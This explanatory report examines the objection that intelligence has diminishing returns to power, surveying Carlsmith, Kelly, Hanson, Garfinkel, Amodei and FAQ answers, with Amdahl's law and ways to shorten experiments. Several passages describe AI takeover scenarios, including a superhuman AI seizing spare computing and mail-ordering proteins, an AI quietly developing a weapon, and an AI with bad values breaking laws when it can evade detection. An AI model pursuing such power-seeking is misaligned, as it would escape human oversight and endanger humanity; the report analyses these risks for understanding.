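# Diminishing returns to intelligence: the objection to AI risk and how proponents' FAQs answered it

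## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns to intelligence is an objection to the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. People who raise it often grant that machines may become far smarter than any person, but they doubt that each further gain in intelligence would give as much control over events as the one before. Their reasons are that some systems are too chaotic to predict, experiments take time, data is missing and some plans need other people's agreement. A mind that thinks a thousand times better than a good engineer might get a bridge built only a little sooner, since the concrete still has to cure and the council still has to vote.

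### The premise under attack

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, summarizes the case for catastrophe as follows. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, "and so gain the power to achieve their goals". They will then mostly control the future and steer it away from what people value. Someone who believes intelligence has diminishing returns can accept nearly all of this but deny that high competence would give the systems that much power.

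Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a similar case to look for holes in it ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future). In her version, superhuman systems might destroy humanity quickly, through technology design and scheming. Or they might gather control slowly, because their far greater intelligence would let them gain more power and resources than we could. She adds that minds only mildly beyond our own may be able to find some highly destructive ideas, in which case AI would need much less intelligence to pose this risk.

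The fullest version comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
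2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

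Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Doubts about returns to intelligence apply mainly to premise 5. A system could beat every human strategist and do a trillion dollars of damage, yet gain little from another large improvement in strategic skill when facing armies, courts and people who can cut the electricity.

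Carlsmith backs his premises with a broader picture in which intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world". The usual evidence for this is the position of humans among the animals. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, for example, seemingly because of our minds more than our muscles. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If the comparison shows anything about returns to intelligence, it is that they were tiny between mouse and chimpanzee and enormous between chimpanzee and human. That unevenness makes the comparison a poor basis for extrapolating in either direction, as does not knowing how much of the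 human advantage came from culture and technology.

### Intelligence, power and returns

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of cognitive abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly excludes broader notions like "achieving objectives". If intelligence meant the ability to achieve objectives, more of it would mean more power by definition, and the diminishing-returns objection would be self-contradictory.

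Power is the ability to achieve one's goals in the world. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, and he lists resources such as money, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve for a given gain in cognitive ability. They diminish when each further gain of the same size adds less to what the agent can achieve.

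One common reason to expect diminishing returns is that something other than thinking, such as running an experiment or getting permission, becomes the bottleneck once thinking is fast. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, designing it instantly still leaves eight years of testing. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law.

### Four claims that people run together

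The simplest claim, the ceiling objection, is that intelligence has an upper limit and nothing can be much smarter than a human being. The replies to it are fairly strong. Carlsmith observes that the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and that its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit. Neither reply is about what the extra intelligence would accomplish.

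Performance at a particular task can also have a ceiling. People learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly after a little practice, so no machine will ever beat a careful player. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, describes computer play at checkers as perfect since 2007. At arithmetic, by contrast, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. Headroom is a useful word for the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible.

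Even experts find it hard to judge how far their own performance is from the best possible. Arbital relays a remark from human Go masters, who had thought they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play and revised this to three or four after facing the program AlphaGo. If experts misjudge this in a game whose rules fit on a page, their guesses about biology or politics deserve even less trust. A ceiling on one task, such as tic-tac-toe, also does not limit an agent that can choose a different task.

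The diminishing-returns objection proper is that intelligence may keep rising, but each further gain adds less general power to change the world. Chalmers discusses a similar idea, which he calls "correlation obstacles". He writes that we care about an explosion of machine intelligence because we care about specific capacities, such as doing science, taking over the world and bringing about peace. He considers it a substantive open question whether those capacities rise along with the kind of intelligence that machines can amplify, though he suspects that enough of them will. AI Impacts lists a related counterargument, that there are many forms of power and an advantage in competence may not outweigh all the others.

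A final claim concerns cognitive reinvestment, the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems at a growing pace, but the gains could shrink with each generation. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total of about 21%, even though no law of nature rules out a smarter machine. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against such an explosion cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding.

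People often confuse the returns to intelligence with another relationship, the one between resources and intelligence. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* takes the published trend for language models and finds that accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of test error, grows as the one-twentieth power of the computing used. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times the computing. This is a steep requirement, but it doesn't establish how useful the added intelligence is.

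### Two curves

Diminishing returns to intelligence are different from a ceiling. If power equals the base-10 logarithm of intelligence, log₁₀(I), each additional unit of intelligence adds less power than the last, but power can still grow without limit. Returns also diminish if power equals I/(I+1), but in that case power approaches 1 and never reaches it.

| Intelligence (I) | Power if it is log₁₀(I) | Power if it is I/(I+1) |
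|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |

On the logarithmic curve, enough intelligence can reach any amount of power, but each extra unit of power requires ten times the intelligence. On the other curve, power levels off even as intelligence grows without limit. Returns diminish on both curves, though neither puts a ceiling on intelligence at the human level. So proving that machines could be a million times as intelligent as people would refute the ceiling objection but not the diminishing-returns objection.

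The two curves also differ in whether they meet a condition that Chalmers states formally. His argument carries over from self-amplifying intelligence to another capacity as long as that capacity follows intelligence "loosely", meaning that for any level of the capacity, however high, some level of intelligence guarantees it. The logarithm meets this condition, but I/(I+1) does not, because power stays below 1 however high intelligence rises. Someone who believes returns are logarithmic can therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion that other capacities would explode along with intelligence, and reply that this would take an absurd amount of intelligence.

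Even if we knew the curve, we would need to know where humans fall on it to work out how much more powerful a machine could be. Under the earlier formula, I/(I+1), a machine could never have more than twice human power if humans have 1 unit of intelligence, but it could have up to about a hundred times human power if they have 0.01 units.

These curves are illustrations, and neither axis has an agreed unit. Chalmers concedes that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling affects the objection too. If intelligence is counted in powers of ten, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3, the logarithmic curve becomes a straight line and returns no longer diminish. The other curve has a ceiling however intelligence is measured, but the ceiling's importance depends on what the power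 axis measures. If 0.91 and 0.99 are the stronger side's chances of winning a conflict, its odds rise from about 10 to 1 to about 100 to 1, and the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 9% to 1%. It is probably more productive to argue about specific outcomes, such as whether a system with a given lead in planning and research could develop a new weapon in a year, than about the shape of returns in general.

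### Returns can also increase

Over some ranges, small gains in ability bring larger and larger benefits. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work through a simple case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can finish with success rate s is therefore about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of one half, a step accuracy of 90% allows about 7 steps, 99% allows 69 and 99.9% allows 693. The first gain in accuracy is nine percentage points and the second is less than one, but each makes the longest task about ten times longer.

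The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake, but Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of real language models changes over a task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then fed in words and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when their context contained earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5 did best, completing more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up completed 432. These results are decent evidence that returns to reliability can rise steeply, but weak evidence about power, since a long sum involves no opponent and no waiting for an experiment to finish.

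Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a much larger claim in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used on it, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, the logarithm could cancel the exponential, and value would rise in proportion to resources. If value grows faster than that, each additional unit of resources adds more value than the last. Altman offered no evidence for super-exponential growth, but concluded from it that investment should keep growing exponentially, which would benefit OpenAI because it needs investment.

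### Proponent FAQs

People who consider AI risk catastrophic have often written introductions for newcomers as lists of questions or objections with answers, which this report calls proponent FAQs. The format suits some objections better than others. "Isn't there a limit to how smart anything can be?" can be answered well in a paragraph by pointing out that brains are small and slow, that computers need not be, and that there is no reason to expect that evolution stopped at the maximum. The diminishing-returns objection takes longer to answer, because someone answering it has to distinguish intelligence from power, specify which activity is in question, admit that some activities leave little room for improvement, and estimate how much a more intelligent agent would gain in the rest, without an agreed unit for measuring the gain.

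A writer with only three paragraphs will be tempted to answer whether intelligence has a ceiling, which takes less space than answering whether greater intelligence keeps bringing greater power. The writer may not notice the difference, because both questions sound like doubts about "limits". FAQs are therefore likely to neglect the question of returns, though this doesn't prove that any particular author did, and a well-chosen example can address it in a few lines. One test is whether the answer would give a reader who already believes that machines will be a million times more intelligent than people any reason to expect them to be much more powerful.

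## What did Kelly, Hanson, Garfinkel and Amodei argue?

Of these four writers, only Kevin Kelly and Dario Amodei say outright that extra intelligence runs into limits that thinking can't remove. Robin Hanson's main claim is about how abilities grow and spread, and Ben Garfinkel mainly points out weaknesses in the classic arguments for catastrophe. Kelly and Amodei disagree about the danger. Kelly told his readers in 2008 that they could relax, while Amodei, who runs an AI company, considers the risks serious.

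### Kelly on intelligence and work

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made his case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. Unlike people who raise the ceiling objection, he writes that nothing in the universe or in our minds appears to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and that a smarter one is probably possible too. He then supposes that such a machine appears on 12 February 2045, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. He chose the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to bring explosive progress by that year.

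Kelly was answering a scenario from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In that scenario, a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. It works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, then emails rush orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced machines. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it.

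Kelly gives two main reasons why thinking alone isn't enough. The first is missing data. Nobody could work out how the human body ages by reading all the scientific literature, because the answer isn't in it. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The second reason is time. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism won't speed up because the experimenter thinks faster. Computer simulations help, but someone still has to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

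This is a good argument against the two-day scenario. It is a much weaker reason not to worry about AI, because Kelly also expects that AI will "hopefully" speed up discovery significantly, and he never estimates by how much. If AI compressed forty years of medical research into four, progress wouldn't be instant, but the world would still change enormously. His examples also all involve learning something new about nature. An AI seeking power might gain much of it by using what people already know, such as how to write software or persuade an official.

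### A reply that drifts toward the ceiling

*Think Twice* (2013), a long blog essay, answers Kelly by asking how much data a conclusion needs and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

On data, *Think Twice* lists inventions that came surprisingly late. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze astronomical calculator with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made machinery of similar complexity. These cases are decent evidence that useful ideas can go unnoticed. But they were picked in hindsight, and the paper itself allows that gears may have needed a larger and more stable civilization.

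Its other example is a six-by-seven-pixel portrait of Napoleon that half the people in one experiment recognized. This is weaker evidence about science than it seems, because the participants already knew Napoleon's face, and choosing among familiar faces takes far less information than discovering an unknown fact about cells.

*Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, making them more efficient, running many in parallel and choosing better ones. It describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn, but gives no evidence for that ratio. Parallel experiments save time only when they don't depend on one another. If ten experiments take a year each and each needs the result of the one before, they will take ten years however many robots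 are available. *Think Twice* doesn't directly answer the collider example.

Although the essay is devoted to thinkism, much of the rest of it argues that minds far beyond ours are possible, partly because neurons are so much slower than computer chips. Kelly had already granted in 2008 that such minds were probably possible. The essay also calls it absurd for him to expect a ten-million-fold speedup in thinking to have a negligible effect on science, although it quotes the sentence in which he hopes for significant acceleration.

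### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kelly broadened his criticism in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which the online magazine Backchannel first published in April 2017. He attributes five assumptions to people who fear a superhuman AI and counters each with a claim of his own. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a reply, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. The table classifies Kelly's five claims and shows how far this reply and *Think Twice* address each one. *Think Twice* appeared four years before Kelly's list, so it answers the list only where he repeated earlier arguments or where its own arguments happen to apply.

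| Kelly's counter-claim | Kind of claim | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Doubt about the concept | CITP answers at length |
| 2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs | Doubt about generality | CITP says superintelligence need not resemble ours |
| 3. Cost will constrain attempts to copy human thinking in other materials | Doubt about humanlike machines | CITP gives the same answer |
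| 4. Dimensions of intelligence are not infinite | Ceiling objection | CITP says superintelligence need not be limitless; *Think Twice* argues that there is room above us |
| 5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Diminishing-returns objection | *Think Twice* answers the 2008 version; CITP does not argue against it |

Kelly supports the first counter-claim with examples from animals. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a scale that ranks a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. CITP responds that a baseball center fielder needs many separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is better than the reply's author at all of them. One player can therefore be better than another without anyone deciding how much each skill counts, and the same is true of minds.

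This answers the claim that the idea is "meaningless", but it doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that beats us at everything. Kelly's second counter-claim gives a reason for doubt. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do nothing best. But the trade-off may matter less than he thinks. Kelly observes that machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine does everything better than an average person. A group of specialized AI systems working together could likewise outdo people at thinking, even if none of them were general-purpose.

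Kelly's fourth counter-claim is the ceiling objection. He reasons that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as scientists know, so intelligence is probably finite too, and he asks why the limit couldn't be at the human level or just above it. But the existence of a limit is no reason to expect it to be near the human level. The limit on speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is more than twenty million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

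In the same passage, Kelly argues that only the inputs to AI are growing exponentially. He quotes Kurzweil as saying that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and software complexity. This is a claim about what it takes to produce intelligence rather than the returns to it. Kelly's argument also fits badly with his statement that nobody has a measure of intelligence, because without one he can't know that machine intelligence was failing to double.

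Kelly's fifth counter-claim repeats his criticism of thinkism, often word for word, with a fuller argument about simulation. He writes that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that one that left out nothing would run slower than reality. That seems right, but a simulation can leave out a great deal and still give the right answer. Engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand without modelling each atom of steel. How much biologists can safely leave out is an empirical question, which Kelly's argument doesn't settle. He also extends his criticism to cognitive reinvestment, arguing that a smart machine can't design a smarter one by thought alone because inventing new kinds of minds also takes data and trial and error.

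CITP's most general reply is that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on all five points. This is true, but it doesn't answer his fifth point, which was that a superintelligence might have to wait for laboratory results. The reply doesn't address how long that wait would be.

Kelly ends more cautiously than his title suggests. He says he could be wrong, puts the chance of a runaway superhuman AI above zero, and agrees that engineers should work on making AI friendly. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, saying it deserves some attention but shouldn't govern policy on everything else. His 2008 essay is the better source for the diminishing-returns objection because he accepted there that machines would probably become smarter than people. By 2017 he disputed that too, so people replying to him had four other claims to discuss besides diminishing returns.

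### Hanson on tools and insights

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly, and the main question was whether one small project could build such an AI and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson later described this "local" explosion in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In this scenario, a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in software architecture and apply it to the system.

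Hanson opens the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, so a set of tools can form a loop in which each helps to improve the next. Occasionally the loop is so short and strong that the whole set improves rapidly, which Hanson calls a storm. Storms usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start one in private and keep the improved tools to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

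Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he gave a demonstration that included the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson calls this close to ideal conditions for a takeoff. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts it would have changed much if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools, he writes, need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and those usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

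Engelbart is one case, and his tools didn't change his team's brains, which Yudkowsky thinks is the crucial difference. He puts most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and thinks this explains why human brains took over the world while Engelbart didn't. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would have a much faster feedback loop than a team that builds itself a better text editor. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than teams of people with tools.

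In *The Betterness Explosion*, a blog post from June 2011, Hanson expressed his doubt through a parody in which someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to improve first himself, then the theory, and soon everything around him. Nobody expects this, because what makes a cup of tea better has little to do with what makes a car better. Hanson thinks a general theory of intelligence that makes a mind better at everything is similarly unlikely. In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, one of his chapters in the debate volume, he makes the comparison with cities. A great city depends on a vast number of details that suit one another, and it would be odd to expect one brilliant theory of urban design to let a single city outgrow all the others.

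A hostile commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, called the concept of a general theory of betterness foolish and objected to its use against theories of intelligence. The complaint has some merit, because tea and cars share no mechanism, but chemistry, chess and persuasion might share one, such as the ability to learn from examples. Amodei offers some support for this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he says that a simple training objective plus a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour, and that many neuroscientists haven't absorbed this lesson. Hanson could reply that the data contains the thousands of small insights, since a large community of people had to write it. The success of learning from data is therefore evidence against the idea that every ability needs its own design, but less clearly against the idea that a small team can't get far without everyone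 else's accumulated work.

Most of this concerns how hard it is to become smarter across the board, and who benefits when it happens. Hanson comes closer to the diminishing-returns objection in an exchange about manufacturing. When Yudkowsky suggests that a smart AI could order proteins by mail without raising alarm, Hanson answers that taking over the world might need more than a few proteins. Yudkowsky replies that ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson responds that this assumes extreme intelligence, because a week-old machine with no other visible effect on the world would already have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than everyone else's combined.

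Kelly had attacked the same kind of scenario two months earlier, but objected to a different part of it. He says that no amount of thought could supply the missing knowledge. Hanson leaves open that enough intelligence might supply it, but doubts that a small, isolated project would acquire that much intelligence so soon.

### Garfinkel on sudden jumps and loose concepts

Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he gave his 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, at an effective altruism conference. He accepted that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but questioned whether people alive today could do much to steer the outcome. He also thought the classic arguments for an accidental catastrophe relied on loosely defined concepts, such as general intelligence and optimization power, and tended to assume a sudden jump to a very powerful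 system. He discussed these arguments in more detail in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

Garfinkel mainly criticizes the assumption of sudden jumps and the use of loose concepts, rather than arguing from diminishing returns. Gradual progress and diminishing returns are easy to confuse because both would make a rapid takeover less likely. But AI could advance gradually while each gain in intelligence brought as much power as the one before. People would then have time to find faults in weak systems before they built strong ones, but the strong ones would still be very powerful. AI could also jump suddenly to a high level of intelligence and then have to wait for experiments to finish. Garfinkel's complaint about concepts applies to the diminishing-returns objection as well, since there is no agreed way to measure a gain in intelligence.

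### Amodei on what limits a country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate how much good "powerful AI" could do in its first five to ten years if things go well. He assumes this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

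Amodei rejects two extreme predictions about powerful AI. The first is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, which he thinks ignores the time needed to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that limited data and social obstacles would keep it from adding much. He considers this equally implausible, though he says that the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern. He thinks the benefit of greater intelligence varies by task, and he compares it to a familiar problem in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period.

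He guesses at five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at their own pace, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei thinks superintelligent physicists might not do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
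- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many useful changes. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced their impact.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

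The first two factors are close to Kelly's argument, and the physics example is almost the same as his collider. Amodei differs mainly in expecting bottlenecks to matter less over time. They would hold intelligence back heavily at first, but people could use intelligence to get around more and more of them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or help to reform clinical trials. Some bottlenecks would never disappear, and physical laws would not change at all. Returns to intelligence therefore depend on the period considered, and may be much larger over ten years than over a few days.

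#### Tenfold progress in biology

Amodei's most detailed estimate is for biology. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He argues that returns to intelligence are high for these discoveries because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and because many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He adds that the successful projects were often small and poorly supported, and that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

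Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. His evidence is suggestive at best. A researcher who makes one famous discovery gets money and talented students, and these may help produce the next one. Some of the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing presumably went to experiments that nobody could have skipped. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he calls his figures guesses.

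Even this optimistic guess implies steep diminishing returns. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million researchers if their work simply added up, but Amodei's central estimate is a tenfold gain in discoveries. The comparison is rough because the copies wouldn't all be studying biology. Amodei also mostly argues that biology would benefit from many more talented researchers, and he gives much less reason to expect a particular benefit from one mind far more intelligent than any of them.

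Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 a year, if experiments impose a delay at the start and can then run in huge numbers. Suppose there is no progress for two years, and then 200 years' worth in each calendar year. The total would reach 1,000 by the end of the seventh year. A bottleneck of this kind rules out a sudden transformation but still allows an enormous one a few years later.

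Amodei's best example of a limit that better science can loosen is clinical trials. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. When a treatment works very well, its effect shows up sooner and regulators can move faster, as they did when they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei thinks even that was too slow and would have preferred about two. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Cowen co-founded, quotes the passage on marginal returns but puts more weight than Amodei does on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints.

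#### Limits and danger together

In a footnote, Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, "precisely because of the 'decreasing marginal returns to intelligence'" that his essay describes. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors would eventually limit its effects. Amodei makes this diminishing-returns objection even though he expects machines to outperform Nobel Prize winners.

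Amodei doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In a later essay about risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that AI at this level raises "civilizational concerns" for him. He counts laws and other human constraints as limits partly because an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get around them. If the AI has bad values, he writes, "we're back to talking about risks". Such an AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it would obey laws only when it couldn't get away with breaking them.

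## How far can better thinking replace experiments and data?

Kelly and Amodei agree that even a superhuman machine would have to wait for experiments. How much this would slow it down depends on what share of a project is spent waiting and how far a better thinker can shorten the wait.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. The rule that bears his name applies to any job with several steps. If a share p of the time goes to steps that become s times faster, and the other steps stay the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

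1/((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, this can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

The online FAQ for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a trip to the grocery store to show that speeding up one part of a task is limited by the time the other parts take. The example appears under the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the store, so the trip can be at most three times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the same is true of AI, writing that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

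If a research project is half thinking and half waiting, thinking a thousand times faster makes it about twice as fast, and thinking a million times faster adds almost nothing more. This is the diminishing-returns objection in its clearest form, but it assumes that the waiting takes as long as before. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, with two spent travelling and one in the store. A car that cuts the travel to 0.2 hours makes the trip 2.5 times faster, and even a teleporter would make it only 3 times faster. If the shopper with the car also learns to find everything in half an hour, the trip takes 0.7 hours, about 4.3 times faster than the original, and the limit on gains from faster travel rises from 3 to 6.

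The table shows how much faster a project would become if thinking took no time at all.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Waiting unchanged | Waiting halved | Waiting cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 11 times |

Amodei's guess of tenfold progress in biology therefore requires much less waiting as well as fast thinking. AI would have to cut the waiting fivefold if biologists spend half their time waiting, and ninefold if they spend 90% of it waiting.

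Amdahl's law also describes how much faster a single job can be finished. A laboratory waiting for one experiment can start others, so a field could produce many more results a year even if no single result arrived sooner. That would matter a great deal for medicine over a decade, but it would help less if an AI had to develop one particular weapon before anyone noticed what it was doing.

### Ways to wait less

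Yudkowsky and Soares think the grocery trip makes the problem look worse than it is, because a good enough thinker needs fewer and quicker experiments. They suggest six ways to save time:

1. *Reuse old data.* Earlier observations sometimes contain the answer already. Their example is AI that learns to pilot robots, sometimes in pure simulation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, may be a better one. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories, and it can often predict in minutes a shape that would take months to measure.
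2. *Find a faster test that is just as reliable.* Doctors testing an HIV drug can measure the virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see who falls ill. But somebody has to establish that the fast measure tracks what matters. Two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out, in a large trial that began in the 1980s, to make heart-attack survivors more likely to die.
3. *Run many fast but unreliable tests in parallel.* Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of tests, so 100 tests that are each ten times as noisy can match one good test. Errors that all the tests share don't shrink. A thousand experiments on mice won't reveal a side effect that only people suffer.
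4. *Combine tests and untangle the results.* To find one contaminated sample among 1,000, a laboratory can number the samples in binary and mix them into ten pools, one for each digit. The pools that test positive spell out the number of the bad sample, so ten simultaneous tests do the work of hundreds.
5. *Build faster apparatus.* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that carries the genetic code for every drug an AI wants to make, or one that takes instructions by radio instead of waiting for human technicians. This is the most speculative suggestion, and an AI would have to develop the bacterium with today's slow methods.
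6. *Design for every outcome.* An AI could take its ten best guesses about how something works and build a device that functions whichever is right. They say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This gets expensive as the unknowns multiply, since ten unknowns with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. It also fails if the truth isn't among the guesses.

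Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which they say people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only 1.15 times faster, although the original plan presumably counted on some improvement. The rapid mapping in the last two years is better evidence that people can greatly speed up the slow part of a project. But reading DNA is a favourable case, because laboratories can read many stretches at once and don't have to wait for organisms to age.

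AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, gives five replies in *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*. Three overlap with the list above: approximate simulations can replace many experiments, theory can partly substitute for data, and experiments can run in parallel unless each depends on a long chain of earlier results. A fourth is that nanoscale experiments can be extremely fast because the distances are so short. This speed applies only to the reactions themselves, since somebody still has to prepare the samples and read the results with ordinary equipment.

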